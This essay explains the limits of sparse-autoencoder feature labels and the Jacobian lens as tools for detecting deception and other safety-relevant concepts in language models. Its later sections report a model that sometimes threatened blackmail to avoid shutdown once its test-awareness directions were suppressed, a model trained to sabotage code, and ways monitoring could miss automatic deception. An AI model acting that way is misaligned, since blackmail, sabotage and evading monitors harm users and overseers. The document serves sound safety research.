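A sparse autoencoder is itself an unsupervised learner, with an inductive bias toward explaining activity with few features. This bias can produce a feature that does not correspond to any single property in the original network.

Suppose a language model has one direction for lies and another for money, at right angles, and every lie in the recorded texts is about money. Each lie then produces one unit of activity along each direction. The autoencoder can reconstruct this activity perfectly with two features in amounts of 1 each, for a total of 2, or with a single feature pointing halfway between them, in an amount of √2 (about 1.41). The single feature has the lower penalty because its total is smaller. But a later lie about a medical test and an honest remark about a mortgage would both give an activity of about 0.71 along the merged direction,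 so the feature's activity would not distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Training an autoencoder to use few features can also leave gaps in what a feature detects. Paulo and Belrose describe cases in which an autoencoder has one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". The general feature may not activate on "lion" because the specific one already accounts for the word. Researchers call this absorption. Similarly, a feature for deception might miss tax fraud if another feature covers it, and an engineer who read only the label would not know about the gap.

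### When the best examples mislead

The most active texts can make a poor label look perfect. In an invented example, researchers run 100,000 texts through a language model, and one feature is active on 1,000 of them. The 20 texts that activate it most all concern deception, so the feature gets the label "deception". The researchers then read everything:

| | About deception | About something else | Total |
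|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Feature silent | 300 | 98,700 | 99,000 |
| Total | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

Only 300 of the 1,000 texts that activate the feature concern deception, so the label's precision is 30%. Those 300 are half of the 600 texts about deception, so its recall is 50%. The feature is still informative, since a text that activates it is 50 times as likely as the average text to concern deception. But someone who had seen only the top 20 texts would expect the label to be far more accurate.

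Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the feature agrees with the label on 99% of the texts. A program that always answered "not deception" would be right on 99.4%.

Automatic scoring might hide it too. Suppose a language model uses the label to judge 10 random texts on which the feature is active and 10 on which it is silent. The model would get about 3 of the active texts and nearly all the silent ones right, for a score of about 0.65. But *Sparse Transformer* (2026) samples active texts in proportion to how strongly the feature responds. If 9 of the 10 active texts concerned deception, the score would be about 0.95. The 300 missed texts would hardly affect either score, because 10 random silent texts would usually include none of them.

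*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that its feature labels scored significantly lower on randomly chosen text than when the test included the text that activated each feature most strongly. The autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives the paper tested, so the labels carried some information.

The choice of texts can also mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that a single unit of BERT, or a combination of units, can appear to represent one simple concept when it actually represents something far more complex. The paper attributes this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the usual collections of text, which cover only a narrow range of the sentences people could write. A unit's top texts from a different collection might therefore suggest a different label.

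Typical feature labels fall well short of perfect, even by the usual score. Paulo and Belrose labelled every feature in two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, and tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and only a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8.

### Good labels for untrained networks

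A label can also be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left the copies unable to write a sentence.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model labelled each feature, then used the label to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model they tested, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained one, though the gap was wider in small models. When the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh random noise, scores fell to near chance.

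The likely explanation is that a random network still responds consistently to each word it receives, so a feature that is active only on "lion" is easy to label correctly. To test this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. They used entropy, which is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one word and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones. A feature that responds to deceit in many different wordings is therefore better evidence of learning than one that responds to the word "lie".

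The problem may be worse for text than for other data, because a rare word already identifies a concept. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, they set the features' directions at random and kept them fixed. In another, they did the same with the weights that determine which texts activate each feature. In a third, each direction could move during training but had to stay close to its random starting point. The table compares these partly random autoencoders with fully trained ones.

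| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results are less damning than they look, because training in the third version still had room to find real structure. In that version, the cosine similarity between a direction and its starting point (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) could not fall below 0.8. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and also reach 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting point. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so 0.6 is a strong resemblance. Still, good scores on these four tests don't show that a feature's direction matches one the network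 uses.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, so that they could check which ones autoencoders found. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the directions; one popular type found three. The fourth type, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features per input, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%.

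The directions they found were nearly all among the most common ones, because common directions contribute most to the reconstruction error. A network may rarely represent a nerve agent or a plan to mislead its user, so an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may miss the features that a safety team most wants to find.

### Different runs, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model and the same texts in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the matches as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its direction and the weights that activate it each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its match's.

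By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features in a small Pythia model. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its closest available match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of about 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Shared features had better labels on average, but a single run misses some features that people could easily interpret.

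Finding no feature for deception is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent deception, since another run might find one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a complete list of what the network uses. Chance also mattered in the earlier result on disentangled representations, where it affected what a network learned more than the choice of method did.

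Autoencoders that penalise total activity, as in the formula above, learned features that overlapped more between runs than those of TopK autoencoders. Longer training also increased the overlap. But TopK recovered the known directions best in Korznikov's artificial data, so the most consistent method is not necessarily the most accurate.

### Shortcuts that pass from one model to another

Even if two runs agree, a feature may respond to something that usually accompanies what its label names. In the invented collection where cows always stand on grass, a feature that responds to grass would pass every test as a feature for cows. A feature labelled "dangerous chemistry" could likewise respond to the style of safety data sheets, in which case it would respond to a warning label on bleach and miss a dangerous recipe written in slang.

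Shortcuts can also spread, because researchers build new systems on a small number of existing networks. Lao examined 287 papers with "unsupervised" in their titles from a leading computer vision conference between 2020 and 2025. A growing share relied on a network that someone else had trained, and much of this reliance was on a few families, such as DINO and CLIP. Lao warns against crediting a method with something it inherited, and this warning also applies to labels. If two teams find similar features in two systems built on DINO, the second finding adds little support for the label, because both systems may have inherited the same shortcut.

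### Interventions that work

The best evidence that people can read features comes from experiments in which researchers change a feature and predict what the network will do. Many recent examples come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Instead of finding features first and labelling them afterwards, Gurnee and colleagues start with words. For each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, they look for the direction that makes the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later in the text. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

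word probabilities = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Here h is the activity at a middle layer, and J is a table of how a small change in each part of h affects the activity at the last layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. For example, if a small change to one number in h changes a number in the last layer by three times as much in one text and by the same amount in another, the average over those two texts is 2. U is the model's own table for turning last-layer activity into a score for each word, norm rescales the activity, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity disposes the model to say. Averaging over many texts separates this general disposition from the effects of any one context.

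In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), for example, the lens shows "spider" partway through Claude's processing of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the "France" direction with the one for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. A label that fit only by coincidence would be unlikely to predict all four changes.

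Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activity. They told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. Then they split the model's fuller representation of each concept into a part made of a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6% or 7% of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength.

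Some of this success follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on the model's output. It is therefore not very surprising that strengthening the "rugby" direction makes Claude output "rugby". The spider result is better evidence because the answer was "6", not "ant".

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, considers another explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The directions for France and Paris might overlap, so that changing the country also changes the capital directly. He thinks the data on Claude count against this, because in the relevant layers swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer. But when his team repeated such tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer always worked better.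 The arithmetic and poetry tests also failed on Qwen, possibly because the model was weaker or the team made mistakes, while a test with several languages succeeded. Nanda accepts the study's central claim that models keep intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read.

The lens has also produced hints that matter for safety. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and had material it could use to blackmail him. It never did, but before it wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that it had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these and related words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. In another model, which researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" on ordinary requests where the model's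 output looked harmless.

Nanda is more cautious about the blackmail result. Suppressing the direction for "fake" may simply stop the model from saying the word, which can itself affect what the model does next. He also notes that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way may make the signs unusually easy to find. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations an investigator had not considered, less good at confirming them, and prone to many false positives. People readily see a story in moving triangles, and they are likely to see one in a list of words that includes "secretly" and "fraud".

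The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage in the past tense, it did so correctly, but "past" did not appear in the readout. The word did appear once they asked the model when the events had taken place. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage but went on writing fluent Spanish. If deceiving users became as automatic as grammar, the lens might not show it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring with the lens is enough for safety.

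Sparse autoencoders remain useful partly because they are not limited to single words. Korznikov et al. cite two 2025 studies (Smith et al. and Wu et al.) in which autoencoders underperformed on practical tasks. Nanda still expects autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the lens does, along with more unimportant ones and more noise.

Another approach is to build a network that is easier to read from the start. *Sparse Transformer* describes a language model in which only a few units in each group can be active at once. Labels for 100 of its units scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.605 for one that predicted text equally well. This design needs no separate autoencoder, but the labels still depend on the same kind of score.

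### Whether networks should share our concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect networks to have features that people can understand. According to this hypothesis, the world is organised so that very different learners will arrive at many of the same concepts. If this is true, a network's feature for trees is likely to match the human concept, because both depend on how trees differ from everything else.

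In a 2015 post on shared concepts, Kaj_Sotala suggested that engineers could also train for the match, by requiring an AI's internal activity to be similar enough to a brain's that a program trained to recognise concepts in brains would recognise them in the AI. A commenter, jacob_cannell, proposed connecting the AI's internal state to a language network that would write its thoughts to a text file, which is similar to what the J-lens now does. Kaj_Sotala replied that the AI's concepts would keep changing, so the language network might need constant retraining without reliable examples to learn from. jacob_cannell added that the AI might eventually realise people were reading its thoughts.

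Edges are the best-supported case. The same commenter noted that both the first visual area of the cortex and many vision networks come to detect them. The agreement between networks about which items are near neighbours is further evidence, though some of that agreement could come from people's choices of pictures and words.

The hypothesis is less reassuring about the concepts safety teams care about most. "Dangerous chemistry" is more like "weed" than "edge", because what counts as dangerous depends on people's purposes. Chlorine disinfects swimming pools and has also been used as a weapon. A network could represent the molecule exactly as a chemist does and still have no single feature for the uses that worry us.

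Deception is a better candidate, at least for language models. Predicting the next line of a crime novel is easier with a record of who is lying to whom, so training favors keeping one. But a feature that tracks lies in novels might not be active when the model itself misleads a user. Even if the network's concept of deception matched ours exactly, an engineer would still have to show that she had found it and that the model used it in its own behavior.

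### Checks on a label

Testing the label on texts that nobody used to write it would have quickly shown that it fits the hypothetical deception feature poorly. Of 20 texts chosen at random from all those that activate the feature, only about 6 would concern deception. To find texts about deception that the feature misses, the engineer also needs a sample of such texts collected without using the feature. About half of these would not activate it.

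She should then work out what these error rates imply for the setting where she means to use the alarm. Suppose she uses the feature to monitor a million conversations, 100 of which are deceptive, and its error rates stay the same. It would catch 50 of the deceptive ones. It would also respond to about 0.7% of the rest, producing roughly 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 140 would be real. The feature might still be useful if a second, more resource-intensive check can sort the real alarms from the false ones.

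Counterexamples can show whether a feature labeled "deception" responds to deception itself or to words about it. An honest newspaper report of a fraud trial is full of such words, while "I've already sent the file" contains none, even when it is a lie. If the feature responds to the report but not to the lie, "mentions of deception" would be a better label. A stricter test would compare pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the speaker knows the statement is false, because topic and style would be the same in both.

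Testing a safety claim about causes requires an intervention. The engineer can check whether the model deceives less often when she weakens the feature and more often when she strengthens it. She should compare the results with those of equally large changes to unrelated features, since almost any large disturbance might alter the behaviour. She should also check that the model can still do other tasks, because a model that produces only nonsense would also deceive less often. Passing these tests would still not prove the label exact, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did as well at targeted edits as the trained ones.

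Testing a feature on unfamiliar inputs is the hardest check to complete. The units in BERT looked simpler than they were partly because common text collections are so narrow, and the metamers showed that a network can respond to noise as it does to a photograph of a cat. An engineer can try other languages, computer code, slang and deliberately disguised requests. She can also have a program search for inputs that activate the deception feature without containing deception, and for deceptive inputs that don't activate it. She can't try everything, so she should state which kinds of input she tested and treat the label as unproven for others.

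How reliably a feature must detect deception depends on what a researcher uses it for. A feature that beats chance by a good margin may be enough to decide which conversations a person should read first. But if she wants to claim that a model is not deceiving anyone because the feature is inactive, she needs high recall on kinds of deception she may not have thought of. None of the methods described here has yet been shown to have such recall.
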